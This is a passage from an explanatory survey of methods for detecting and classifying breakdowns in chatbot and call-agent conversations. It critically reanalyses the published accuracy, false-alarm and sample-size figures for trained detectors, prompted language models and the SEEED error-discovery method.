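| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Text | 64.0% | 52.4% | 57.6 |
| Multimodal Transformer | Text and audio | 63.5% | 55.3% | 59.1 |
| MultConDB | Text and audio | 66.0% | 72.9% | 69.3 |

MultConDB's F1 of 69.3% is lower than S2T2's 82.4%, but its task is far harder. Its 170 test calls average 104 turns, and the recall figures are consistent with one breakdown per call, so only about 1% of turns are breakdowns. Flagging every turn would give an F1 of about 2%. MultConDB found 124 of the 170 breakdowns and wrongly flagged 64 of the more than 17,000 other turns.

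The audio's contribution to the improvement is less certain. The Multimodal Transformer, an existing design for recognising emotion, had the same inputs as MultConDB but scored only 1.5 points above fine-tuned RoBERTa. Most of the improvement came with MultConDB's new design, which the experiments did not test without audio.

Miah and colleagues then tested MultConDB on 94 calls from the following month, after updates to the agent. Its F1 was 71.2, so the updates did not visibly reduce its performance. But every call in both sets contained a breakdown, so neither test measured false alarms on calls that go well, which could matter more. Suppose one call in ten needs a human, and calls that go well produce as many false alarms as the test calls did, about 0.38 each. In 1,000 calls, MultConDB would then catch 73 breakdowns and raise about 376 false alarms, for a precision of 16%. Calls that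 go well might well produce fewer, since some of the false alarms in the test came shortly before a real breakdown, but finding out would require a test on ordinary calls.

### Fine-tuning a language model to give reasons

An encoder with a classification layer outputs three numbers without explaining them. Ghassel and colleagues wanted a detector that could also explain what was wrong, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on the English and Japanese data of DBDC5. A larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, first wrote a reason for each training turn's label. The smaller model then learned to produce both the label and the reason.

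Ghassel and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ in the model with $W + BA$ and trains only $B$ and $A$, which are much smaller matrices. At the rank of 16 they chose, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so training fitted on a single graphics processor.

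The table compares the fine-tuned model, called the Dialogue Disruption Monitor, with the same model before fine-tuning and with a detector that always gives the more common answer. The accuracy and F1 scores in the paper imply that about 66% of the English test turns and 46% of the Japanese ones were breakdowns, counting both PB and B. For BETOLD, the table assumes that a third of the test calls failed, as in the full dataset.

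| Test data | Same answer every time | Llama-3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBDC5 English | about 66% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
| DBDC5 Japanese | about 54% | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| BETOLD | about 67% | 60.2% | 67.2% |

Fine-tuning clearly worked in English. It also roughly halved the mean squared error between the model's confidence and the annotators' votes, from 0.091 to 0.049. Ghassel and colleagues did not compare the monitor with a model fine-tuned on labels alone, so it is unknown how much the written reasons contributed. The reasons may also make some labels seem more clear-cut than they were, because the larger model had to justify one label even for turns on which the annotators were almost evenly split.

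The monitor's 81.5% is not directly comparable with S2T2's 77.9%, since S2T2 had to choose among three labels and the test turns also appear to differ. In Japanese, S2T2 is ahead by almost nine points despite the extra label. Ghassel and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Japanese in Llama's pretraining. Lin and Ng also had the labelled Japanese data from all the earlier challenges to train on, so a much smaller encoder with more suitable data may be the better choice for Japanese.

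BETOLD tests transfer, because the monitor's training data included no calls of this kind and no conversations written as codes. The monitor's accuracy of 67.2% is only half a point above that of always answering "no breakdown", a difference of about seven calls if the test set is the usual tenth of the data. Ghassel and colleagues, however, present its seven-point gain over the original model as evidence that it generalises well.

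Fine-tuning also did not make the monitor better at finding failures. Its F1 on failed calls was 59.7, compared with 59.9 before fine-tuning. If a third of the test calls failed, the published scores imply that the original model caught 89% of the failures and wrongly flagged 54% of the other calls, while the monitor caught 73% and wrongly flagged 36%. Fine-tuning had mostly made the model less likely to flag any call. That improves accuracy when two thirds of the calls are sound, but a developer could have achieved much the same effect by raising the confidence threshold for flagging a call with the original model, provided its confidence scores were reliable.

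Terragni and colleagues' small transformer was about 84% accurate on these calls, far better than a language model thousands of times its size. It had trained on more than 10,000 of them and may have learned the clue in how the calls were cut, which the larger model had no chance to learn. Even so, a company with a large archive of its own calls should probably start by training a detector on those. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, and Baidya and colleagues, also trained their 2026 early-warning detectors on finished conversations.

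## Prompting a language model to find breakdowns

A developer with no labelled conversations can still build a detector by describing a breakdown to a general language model and asking it to judge each turn. Two papers from 2025 tested such detectors on data from the fifth Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge (DBDC5). Their results largely agree for Japanese, but for English, GPT-4o's accuracy is about 81% in one paper and 65% in the other, on what seem to be the same 1,950 turns.

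### What goes into the prompt

The prompts in the two papers have much the same parts:

1. **A role.** Ghassel and colleagues tell the model that it is "a dialogue-disruption expert".
2. **A definition.** In their wording, a turn is a breakdown if it is incoherent, irrelevant, or "so disruptive that it prevents the user from continuing smoothly".
3. **Background.** ChatChecker, the testing tool by Mayr and colleagues, adds a list of error types with a short description of each, and a profile of the agent. The profile of their Cambridge tourist agent, for example, mentions that it has no details about what is in the hotel rooms. A detector that knows this has less reason to flag the agent for declining to say whether a room has a kettle.
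4. **The conversation.** The history comes first and the turn to be judged stands apart from it, under its own heading.
5. **The answer format.** The model has to return a reason, a verdict and a number between 0 and 1, in a fixed layout that a program can read.

The annotators judged only how easy it would be to continue the conversation, whereas the definition in the second part of the prompt also includes incoherence and irrelevance. If a user mentions a sore knee and the agent replies that it likes cycling, a model that follows the prompt literally may flag the reply as irrelevant, though many annotators would find it easy enough to answer.

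The number also means different things in different prompts. Ghassel and colleagues ask the model how confident it is in its verdict, so 0.2 means it is unsure. In ChatChecker, the model rates how well the conversation flows, from 0 for a complete breakdown to 1 for a seamless exchange, so 0.2 means the turn is bad. A developer has to convert either number before comparing it with the share of annotators who saw a breakdown. For instance, a confidence of 0.9 that there is no breakdown becomes a breakdown probability of 0.1.

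### Asking for the reason before the verdict

Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so an explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. The verdict can then reflect any contradiction the model identifies while writing the explanation.

Ghassel and colleagues found that this order mattered. When they asked for the verdict first, the explanations tended to be overconfident. They report that asking for the reason first gave more considered verdicts and confidence scores closer to the annotators' votes. They give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. However, the sample prompt in their paper asks for the verdict first.

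*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) provides some independent support from another task. It examined problems that models solved when asked directly but got wrong within a conversation. Four of the models, including DeepSeek V3.2, often answered before explaining, mostly when they had to calculate an amount. Sometimes the explanation led to a different answer, and the models usually didn't acknowledge the conflict. A breakdown detector that answers first could similarly return "no breakdown" and then describe the breakdown well.

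Putting the reason first costs nothing except a short delay before the verdict, so it is a sensible default even without a measured gain.

### Adding examples

A prompt with only instructions is called zero-shot, and one that also includes solved examples is called few-shot. Ghassel and colleagues tried ten models with a zero-shot prompt and several variants of it:

- **Step by step.** The prompt adds the sentence "Let's think step by step."
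- **Two easy examples.** One is a breakdown and the other is not, and more than 80% of the annotators agreed on each.
- **Two hard examples.** Only 60% to 70% of the annotators agreed.
- **Four examples.** The prompt includes both the easy and the hard pair.

Each example shows the model a complete answer, with a reason, a verdict and a confidence score. Llama-3.3 70B generated the reasons, as it did for the fine-tuned model's training data, and the confidence scores came from the annotators' votes.

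The table shows results for five of the models on the full English set. Each cell gives accuracy first, then the mean squared error between the model's confidence and the annotators' votes, where lower is better.

| Model | Zero-shot | Step by step | Two easy | Two hard | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.7%, 0.081 | 82.5%, 0.078 | 83.5%, 0.071 | 81.2%, 0.075 | 84.0%, 0.065 |
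| GPT-4o | 81.4%, 0.092 | 82.3%, 0.091 | 82.7%, 0.072 | 83.5%, 0.051 | 82.0%, 0.058 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.1%, 0.067 | 80.4%, 0.066 | 82.3%, 0.064 | 82.0%, 0.044 | 83.0%, 0.045 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73.2%, 0.091 | 73.4%, 0.121 | 75.6%, 0.089 | 73.7%, 0.083 | 76.4%, 0.069 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.4%, 0.119 | 57.9%, 0.132 | 64.9%, 0.103 | 68.0%, 0.063 | 68.1%, 0.083 |

Asking the models to think step by step made little difference. It changed English accuracy by at most 1.6 points across all ten models, and lowered it for seven of them. This isn't surprising, since the zero-shot prompt already asks for a brief explanation.

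Examples helped the weakest model in the table a good deal, but the three strongest stayed between 80% and 84% accuracy with every prompt. With 1,950 turns, each score has a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so most of the differences in those three rows are too small to act on. Adding two hard examples made five of the ten models more accurate and the other five less accurate.

Confidence scores improved much more consistently. With two hard examples, the squared error fell for all ten models in English. Llama-3.3 70B had the lowest error, 0.040, down from 0.062 without examples. An error of 0.040 corresponds to a typical miss of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4o's zero-shot error of 0.092 corresponds to about 30.

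Part of this improvement may come from the model copying the confidence scores in the hard examples, which are 0.6 to 0.7, instead of answering 0.95 to everything. If 70% of the annotators called a turn a breakdown, an answer of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.063 and an answer of 0.7 has none. But a model could lower its squared error by answering 0.7 on every flagged turn, without getting any better at identifying which turns divide people. A developer who wants to set an alarm threshold on the confidence score should check that the score is higher on turns where more annotators saw a breakdown.

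In Japanese, adding examples sometimes lowered accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 fell from 81.3% with no examples to 71.2% with two hard ones, and its squared error rose from 0.082 to 0.103. At the Japanese base rate of about 46%, the share of sound turns that it wrongly flagged roughly doubled, from 24% to 49%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy also fell by about eight points, while GPT-4o's rose by one. These results contradict Ghassel and colleagues' claim that few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot and step-by-step prompts across their datasets. Examples can change how readily a model flags breakdowns, sometimes for the worse, so they need testing with the particular model and language.

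Models with similar accuracy can also make very different mistakes. In English, the accuracies of Sonnet with four examples and GPT-4o with two hard examples differ by only half a point. At a base rate of 65.5%, their scores imply that Sonnet caught about 96% of the breakdowns and wrongly flagged 38% of the sound turns, while GPT-4o caught about 87% and wrongly flagged 23%.

### Letting the model invent its own examples

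In analogical prompting, the model makes up conversations similar to the one it has to judge and uses them as examples, so the developer doesn't have to supply any. Ghassel and colleagues tested this method and their own version of it, in which the model starts with an easy invented conversation and works up to one about as hard as the real one.

These two prompts produced the paper's highest scores. In English, Sonnet with analogies and Llama-3.3 70B with the graded version both reached 85.5% accuracy. In Japanese, Sonnet with the graded version reached 89.0%. But because the prompts produce long answers and are expensive to run, Ghassel and colleagues tried them on only a random tenth of each dataset.

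The English scores for these prompts are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 200 turns. The standard 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 85.5% is then

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.855 \times 0.145}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or about five points either way. Sonnet's 84.0% on the full set is well within that range. The 85.5% is also the best of 20 results, from ten models and two prompts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one.

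A further problem with the Japanese score is that all 20 Japanese results for these prompts are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of 100 turns, although a tenth of the 2,672 turns would be 267. If the sample was 100 turns, Sonnet's 89.0% means it made 11 mistakes. Its F1 scores of 92.4 for breakdowns and 80.0 for sound turns then mean that it correctly flagged 67 breakdowns and correctly passed 22 sound turns. The 11 mistakes could be missed breakdowns or false alarms, so between 67 and 78 of the 100 turns were breakdowns.

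That is a far higher base rate than the 46% of the full Japanese set. Picking 100 turns one at a time from the full set would almost never give 67 or more breakdowns. Picking a few whole conversations might, since some of the Japanese chatbots broke down much more often than others. The English sample looks normal by comparison, as its scores fit a base rate between 65% and 73% if all the models saw the same turns.

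The Japanese sample's higher base rate made it easier for a model that recognises breakdowns better than sound turns. On the full set with no examples, Sonnet caught about 88% of the breakdowns and correctly passed about 76% of the sound turns. At a base rate of 70%, the same performance would give an accuracy of about 84% instead of 81%. The remaining five points are within the six-point margin of error for a sample of 100. So there is no good evidence that inventing examples helped Sonnet in either language. A fair test would run the zero-shot prompt on the same sample.

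There is some evidence that analogies hurt smaller models. Llama-3.1 8B fell from 73.2% on the full English set to 64.0% with analogies, more than sampling error would easily explain. Ghassel and colleagues report that the smaller models had trouble inventing relevant conversations.

The best results on the full sets are more dependable. Sonnet scored 84.0% in English with four examples and 81.3% in Japanese with none.

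### Calls written as codes

BETOLD, the dataset of phone-repair calls, is harder for prompted models because it contains codes for what the speakers did rather than the words they said. Ghassel and colleagues turned each code into a short line of text naming the speaker, the intent and the kinds of detail mentioned. They then asked the models whether the whole call had failed. For this dataset, the easy examples were calls of 15 to 20 turns, and the hard ones had 21 to 30.

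| Model | Zero-shot | Two hard examples | Four examples | Analogies (a tenth of the calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55.0 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 65.4 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 30.1 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 29.9 |

These are F1 scores for failed calls, in percent. Flagging every call would score 50. Without examples, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 405B scored lower than that because they flagged too few calls. If a third of the test calls failed, as in the full dataset, GPT-4o without examples caught only about 36% of the failures and wrongly flagged 7% of the other calls. With four examples, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 12%.

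Examples probably helped because the prompt alone gives little indication of what a failed call looks like in this dataset. Many calls are missing their endings, so a failed one may stop after the agent offers a date, which looks much like an ordinary booking in progress.

The best F1 is 68.6 on the sample of about 135 calls and 67.0 on the full test set. Both are below the 74.4 that BETOLD reports for the small transformer trained on thousands of these calls.

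Inventing analogies worked badly for most models here. Some skipped the analogies and judged the call directly, while others wrote summaries too short to be useful. The calls are also longer than the chats, so three invented calls plus a copy of the real one often used up the 2,048-token limit before the model produced a verdict.

### Listing the error types in the prompt

Mayr and colleagues instead listed the types of error that an agent can make in their prompt, which gives the model specific faults to look for. They compared this prompt with an earlier zero-shot prompt, published in 2024 by Ghassel and two colleagues, on 1,950 English and 3,200 Japanese turns. With the type list, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.734 to 0.764 in English and from 0.788 to 0.832 in Japanese.

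They also report the base rates, 65.5% in English and 46.75% in Japanese, so it is possible to work out the false positive rates. For ChatChecker in English, the steps are:

1. Recall is 0.818, so out of 1,000 turns, 655 of them breakdowns, the detector correctly flags 0.818 × 655 = 536.
2. Precision is 0.716, so it must flag 536/0.716 = 748 turns in total.
3. The other 212 flagged turns are false alarms.
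4. There are 345 sound turns, so the false positive rate is 212/345, or about 61%.

The table gives the same calculation for each of GPT-4o's results, next to a detector that flags every turn.

| Language | Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Earlier prompt | 65.2% | 0.734 | 73% | 50% |
| English | ChatChecker | 66.9% | 0.764 | 82% | 61% |
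| English | Flags everything | 65.5% | 0.791 | 100% | 100% |
| Japanese | Earlier prompt | 81.9% | 0.788 | 72% | 9% |
| Japanese | ChatChecker | 84.2% | 0.832 | 84% | 15% |
| Japanese | Flags everything | 46.75% | 0.637 | 100% | 100% |

The new prompt is a clear improvement in Japanese. It caught 12 more of every 100 breakdowns and wrongly flagged only six more of every 100 turns without one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall in Japanese also rose by about five points, with no increase in false alarms.

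The English gain probably doesn't reflect better detection. The new prompt raised recall by nine points but the false positive rate by about 12, so the model was mainly flagging more turns, whether or not they were breakdowns. This raises F1 when two thirds of the turns are breakdowns, and flagging every turn would have scored higher than either prompt. The list of types might contribute to the overflagging, because a model looking for 26 or so possible faults will usually find one that fits.

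It is also unclear how much of the Japanese gain comes from the list. The new prompt differs from the old one in other ways, including its definition of a breakdown, an instruction to think step by step, and a setting that forces the model to keep to the answer format. Rerunning the new prompt with only the list removed would show how much the list contributes.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of errors in summaries of conversations, suggests that the choice of error types listed in the prompt matters. It tested how well several language models found made-up content in the summaries when given different lists. The study's own detailed list gave better results than two earlier lists or a basic prompt, at least when the models judged one sentence at a time. For whole summaries, Llama-3.1 70B did best with the basic prompt. Even with the detailed list, performance was only about 60% to 70%.

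### Why do the two papers disagree?

Ghassel and colleagues report 81.4% accuracy for GPT-4o in English with their newer zero-shot prompt, while Mayr and colleagues report 65.2% with the earlier one. Neither paper explains the gap, which is far too large to be sampling error, but their figures rule out some explanations.

The two papers seem to use the same labels. Both merge PB with B by majority vote, and Ghassel and colleagues' scores fit a base rate between about 65% and 67%, a range that includes the 65.5% Mayr and colleagues give.

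The difference in wording is also an unlikely cause. Both prompts describe a breakdown in terms of incoherence, irrelevance and disruption, and both instruct the model to give a reason. In Japanese, GPT-4o did slightly better with the earlier prompt than with the newer one (81.9% against 79.2%), though on somewhat different turns. A prompt that works in Japanese should not lower the same model's score by 16 points in English. A difference between versions of GPT-4o is an unlikely cause for the same reason.

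The scoring method doesn't explain much either. When a model's answer was not in the right format, Ghassel and colleagues used Llama-3.3 70B to judge whether it matched the gold label. A lenient judge could have raised their scores, but GPT-4o should seldom get the format wrong, and such a judge would have raised the Japanese scores too.

The remaining explanation is something specific to how one of the teams processed the English data. The lower figure looks like the odd one, because GPT-4o with the earlier prompt was no more accurate than a detector that flags every turn, yet Ghassel and colleagues' much smaller fine-tuned model was 81.5% accurate. Detectors trained by other groups had also done clearly better than guessing on English data labelled in the same way, even with three possible labels.

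A program that compared some of the verdicts with the labels of the wrong turns would produce this pattern. The base rate and the share of turns that the model flags would stay the same, but accuracy would fall towards chance. GPT-4o flagged almost the same share of English turns in both studies, about 65% and 67%, but this is weak evidence for such a fault because the match could be a coincidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged about 67% of the turns with the earlier prompt and 95% with the newer one, so wording does change how readily a weaker model flags turns. A program that gave the model an incomplete history in English could also have lowered the score.

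Mayr and colleagues have published their evaluation code, so another team could settle the matter by running one prompt through both sets of code and comparing the results turn by turn. Until then, ChatChecker's English scores are a poor guide to how well a prompted detector works, and its Japanese scores are better evidence for the list of error types.

### Newer models

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, most from 2024, and there appear to be no published DBDC5 results for 2026 models. Current models are much stronger at most language tasks, so the scores above probably understate what a prompt can achieve now. How far scores could rise on this data is hard to predict, because people disagree about whether so many of the turns are breakdowns.

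In somewhat newer work on BETOLD, Baidya and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate, after each turn of a call, the probability that the call would eventually fail. They chose the prompt's wording by testing alternatives on separate data, and adjusted the models' probabilities to match the observed failure rates. The detector raised an alarm the first time the probability passed a threshold. At the most favourable threshold, accuracy was 72.7% for GPT-5.2, 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Baidya and colleagues' own small trained detector, with the same kind of threshold, had an accuracy of 79.7%.

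GPT-4o had an accuracy of 77.7% on these calls in 2025, but it read the full record of each call before judging it. The newer models had a harder task because they had to judge unfinished calls and could not withdraw an alarm.

The missing words probably account for much of the difficulty. Baidya and colleagues ran the same test on a company's customer-support chats, which still contained the words, and Gemini 3 Pro was 87.2% accurate, against 81.3% for the small detector with a simple threshold. Gemini also scored higher on records of a software agent carrying out simulated household tasks, with 96.6% against 94.6%. A prompted model seems to do well when it can read what happened in ordinary language, and a trained one when the records are in a private code that it has learned from thousands of examples.

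Subtle failures may remain difficult to detect even for newer models. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on finding hidden disagreements in conversations between people working together, who may believe that they agree. Asking a model to list the disagreements worked poorly. Having it write multiple-choice questions about the conversation tied its judgement to how the participants behaved and raised F1 by 13.5% on average, but the scores remained low. Breakdown detectors might benefit from a similar change. A prompt could ask the model what the user would most likely say next, and then whether that reply moves the conversation forward, instead of asking whether a turn is a breakdown.

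Anyone choosing a prompt today will have to run their own comparison. Two hundred turns from the agent being monitored, each labelled by several people, are enough to measure accuracy to within five or six percentage points. That is not precise enough to tell two good prompts apart, but it would reveal a detector that wrongly flags half of the turns without a breakdown.

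## Assigning an error type automatically

After finding a breakdown, a program can try to assign it an error type, so that developers can count types across thousands of conversations without reading them all. The simplest method is to give a language model a fixed list of types to choose from. Another is to group similar errors, which can reveal types that no existing list includes. In published tests, neither method is accurate enough for a developer to trust the label on a single turn.

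### Choosing from a fixed list

ChatChecker, the testing tool that detects breakdowns with a prompt, also has GPT-4o list every error type that fits. Mayr and colleagues tested this on 2,200 Japanese chatbot turns from a separate part of the DBDC5 data. All were breakdowns that annotators had labeled with error types from an earlier version of the integrated scheme.

A turn can have several error types, so a model's answer can be counted as correct in several ways. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it had for breakfast, and it replies that penguins live in the south. The annotators choose two types, "ignore question" and "topic transition error". The table shows how four possible model answers would score and how often each kind of result occurred in the real test.

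| Model's answer | Exact match | Superset match | Partial match | F1 | Share of the 2,200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two types | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 18.8% |
| The same two and "unclear intention" | No | Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 27.0% |
| Only "ignore question" | No | No | Yes | 0.67 | 7.6% |
| Only "unclear intention" | No | No | No | 0 | 46.6% |

An exact match requires the model and the annotators to list the same types. A superset match requires the model to list all of the annotators' types but allows extra ones, and a partial match requires only one type in common. For F1, precision is the share of the model's types that the annotators also chose, and recall is the share of the annotators' types that the model also listed. In the second row, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.80.

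Over all the turns, ChatChecker had an exact match on 18.8%, a superset match on 45.8% and a partial match on 53.4%. Its average F1 was 40.5%. (The last column of the table comes from subtracting these match rates from one another.)

The scores are low partly because the model assigned too many types, averaging 1.68 per turn against the annotators' 1.12. Its prompt called for all the types that fit, while the annotators' guidelines allowed only a single label for certain types. This difference explains many of the turns in the second row, where the model assigned all the annotators' types plus others, but not the 46.6% of turns where the two lists had nothing in common.

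The model may not have considered some of those turns breakdowns. It was instructed to give types only when there is a breakdown, and ChatChecker missed 16% of the breakdowns in its other Japanese test. If it missed the same share here and returned no types for them, they would make up about a third of the complete mismatches. The model could also choose "ignore expectation", a type that the annotators didn't have. If the prompt also listed the nine extra types for task-oriented agents, the model might have labeled a repeated remark "redundancy" instead of "repetition", which would have counted as wrong.

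People also disagree about types, so no program could score 100%. *Improving Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-Oriented Dialogue Systems* reports a kappa of 0.44. If chance agreement is between 10% and 25%, two people would choose the same type on about 50% to 58% of turns. ChatChecker's partial match rate falls in that range, but it averaged 1.68 guesses per turn. Based on these averages, only about a third of the types it assigned can have matched the annotators'.

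Mayr and colleagues found no earlier system to compare with and don't report how common each error type was. A simple baseline would still have been useful. If "unclear intention" made up a third or more of the errors here, as it did with two of the older Japanese chatbots, a program that always gave that answer would have had more exact matches than ChatChecker. A model newer than GPT-4o might also do better.

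### Finding types that nobody has listed

A fixed list of error types can also miss the errors of newer chatbots, as the data-driven scheme missed wrong information. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) proposes a task that allows for this. A detector trains on conversations with known error types, then receives conversations that may also contain others. It has to group the errors correctly and define any new type it finds.

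Their method, SEEED, does this in five steps:

1. **Summarise.** Llama-3.1 8B summarises the conversation in at most 250 characters, giving extra weight to any error in the agent's last turn. It doesn't see the definitions of the known types, because the detector might then learn to rely on their wording.
2. **Encode.** One BERT encoder turns the conversation into a vector and another does the same for the summary. A small layer combines the two vectors into one.
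3. **Train.** The program adjusts the encoders so that errors of the same known type have similar vectors and errors of different types have dissimilar ones.
4. **Cluster.** A program groups the vectors. In this "soft" clustering, an error can belong partly to several clusters, for example 60% to "ignore question" and 40% to "ignore request", before it receives a final type.
5. **Define.** If a cluster does not correspond to a known type, Llama reads conversations from it and writes a name and a short definition.

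The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SNL}}$$

The first part is cross-entropy on the known types, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. The second part is a version of the soft nearest neighbour loss. For a batch of $N$ errors, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SNL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

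where $y_i$ is the type of error $i$, $\tau$ controls how much more the nearest neighbours count than distant ones, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two vectors:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(x_i, x_j) - m\,[y_i \neq y_j]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two types differ and 0 if they are the same. The loss is low when most of an error's close neighbours share its type. The margin $m$, which Petrak and colleagues set to 0.3, makes errors of other types count as closer than they are, so training has to push them further away.

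Suppose an error has one neighbour of its own type at a distance of 0.4 and one of another type at 0.6, and $\tau$ is 1. Without the margin, the same-type neighbour gets 55% of the total weight and the loss is 0.60. With the margin, the other neighbour counts as being at 0.3, the same-type share falls to 48%, and the loss rises to 0.74. (The published formula has the cosine similarity itself in place of the distance. Taken literally, that would push errors of the same type apart, so the version here uses one minus the cosine.)

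Training works best on confusing examples, so for each error in a batch, SEEED adds one error of the same type and one of a different type, giving priority to errors that an earlier round of clustering put in the wrong group.

### Tests with hidden types

Petrak and colleagues tested SEEED on three English datasets, each with nine error types:

- **FEDI** has 8,433 conversations with errors, in which the agent carries out a task or answers from a document. A language model wrote them and put the errors in deliberately. The types are nine of the ten in the revised scheme that Petrak and colleagues published in 2023.
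- **ABC-Eval** has 394 examples from real chats between people and chatbots, of which only 44 are in the test set.
- **Soda-Eval** has 18,543 examples from machine-written everyday conversations. A language model also helped to label the errors.

To simulate new error types, the researchers hid some of the nine types during training. With 25% hidden, the detector trained on seven types and then classified errors of all nine. They repeated this three times with different hidden types. The table gives the average accuracy on known and hidden types.

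| Detector | FEDI, known | FEDI, hidden | ABC-Eval, known | ABC-Eval, hidden | Soda-Eval, known | Soda-Eval, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| KNN-Contrastive | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| SynCID | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| LOOP | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
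| SEEED | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

KNN-Contrastive, SynCID and LOOP are existing methods for sorting users' messages by purpose that Petrak and colleagues adapted to sort errors. On hidden types, KNN-Contrastive beats SEEED on FEDI, and SynCID ties with SEEED on ABC-Eval. SEEED's lead on Soda-Eval is the only statistically significant one in these columns. SEEED's main advantage is consistency, since each of the other methods does badly on at least one dataset.

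The highest score, 0.68 on ABC-Eval, is also the least certain. The hidden types had only nine, six and ten test examples in the three runs, so one more correct answer could raise a run's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points.

The comparison with GPT-4o is also hard to interpret. The prompt defined all nine types, including the hidden ones, and left out only the examples of the hidden types. GPT-4o therefore had information that SEEED lacked and still did worse. But it had to return the exact name of a type, while a cluster has no name. In studies of this kind, researchers normally match clusters to types afterwards, in whatever way gives the highest score.

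GPT-4o's score of 0.00 on Soda-Eval is below random guessing, even though it had the definitions. The examples may have biased it towards the seven types that had them. When the researchers hid six types, leaving only three with examples, its accuracy on hidden types rose to 0.31. Testing a prompt with definitions but no examples would show whether this is the reason.

With six types hidden, SEEED also loses most of its advantage on hidden types. It scores 0.50 on ABC-Eval and 0.32 on Soda-Eval, while GPT-4o scores 0.49 and 0.31. SEEED is still clearly ahead only on FEDI, where it scores 0.26 against GPT-4o's 0.17.

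### Why the scores stay low

The difficulty seems to come mostly from overlapping categories and long conversations. Petrak and colleagues also used SEEED to sort short questions from the programming site Stack Overflow by topic, and it averaged 0.83 on hidden topics. Questions about different programming languages usually don't look alike. In FEDI, "ignore expectation" and "ignore request" both cover an agent that fails to do what the user wanted, and the models often confused them. Longer conversations also led to more mistakes.

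Some of the gold labels are also doubtful. When a user mentions feeling unwell and the agent recommends seeing a doctor, Soda-Eval often labels the reply a "coherence" error because the user hadn't asked for advice. GPT-4o and a smaller model, Phi-4, sometimes described such replies as error-free. Many readers would agree, but the scoring counts these answers as mistakes.

To find out which parts of SEEED matter, the researchers removed them one after another and tested each version on FEDI. These are averages over the runs with 25%, 50% and 75% of the types hidden:

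| Version | Known types | Hidden types |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary instead of soft clustering | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Also without confusing examples of other types | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Also without confusing examples of the same type | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Also without the margin | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Also without the nearest neighbour loss | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Also without summaries | 0.21 | 0.16 |

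No single part accounts for the performance on hidden types. The margin makes the largest difference, at four points, but removing the parts in a different order might have given a different result. Better summaries also help. With six of FEDI's types hidden, accuracy on those types rose from 0.26 to 0.32 when the summaries were generated by a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 instead of Llama.

SEEED also depends on information a developer won't usually have. It assumes that every conversation ends in an error, so another detector has to find the errors first, and any false alarms would end up in the clusters. The final clustering requires the total number of error types, which nobody knows when some are new. SEEED also gives each turn only one type.

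### Definitions for the new types

Petrak and colleagues compared Llama's definitions with the originals by hand and found that Llama's were fluent and generally close in meaning. Llama also generated the same name for FEDI's "attribute error". For Soda-Eval's "antisocial" type, the original definition mentions only unsafe or inappropriate behaviour, while Llama's specifies offensive language, derogatory terms and an aggressive tone.

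A definition can be good by itself and still be hard to distinguish from another. For FEDI's "ignore question" and "ignore request" types, Llama generated the names "Unaddressed Request" and "Disregarded Request". For "unclear intention" and "ignore expectation", it generated "Misaligned Goal" and "Misaligned Response". A developer given all four names would struggle to decide which one fits a new error. A better test would measure how consistently people apply the generated definitions.

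The check was probably also easier than real use. Llama usually read ten conversations that SEEED had assigned to the right type, whereas SEEED's clusters were very mixed. With two types hidden, their adjusted Rand index was between 0.15 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is random grouping and 1 is a perfect match with the true types. A definition based on ten random members of such a cluster might describe several errors.

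### Failures of agents that use tools

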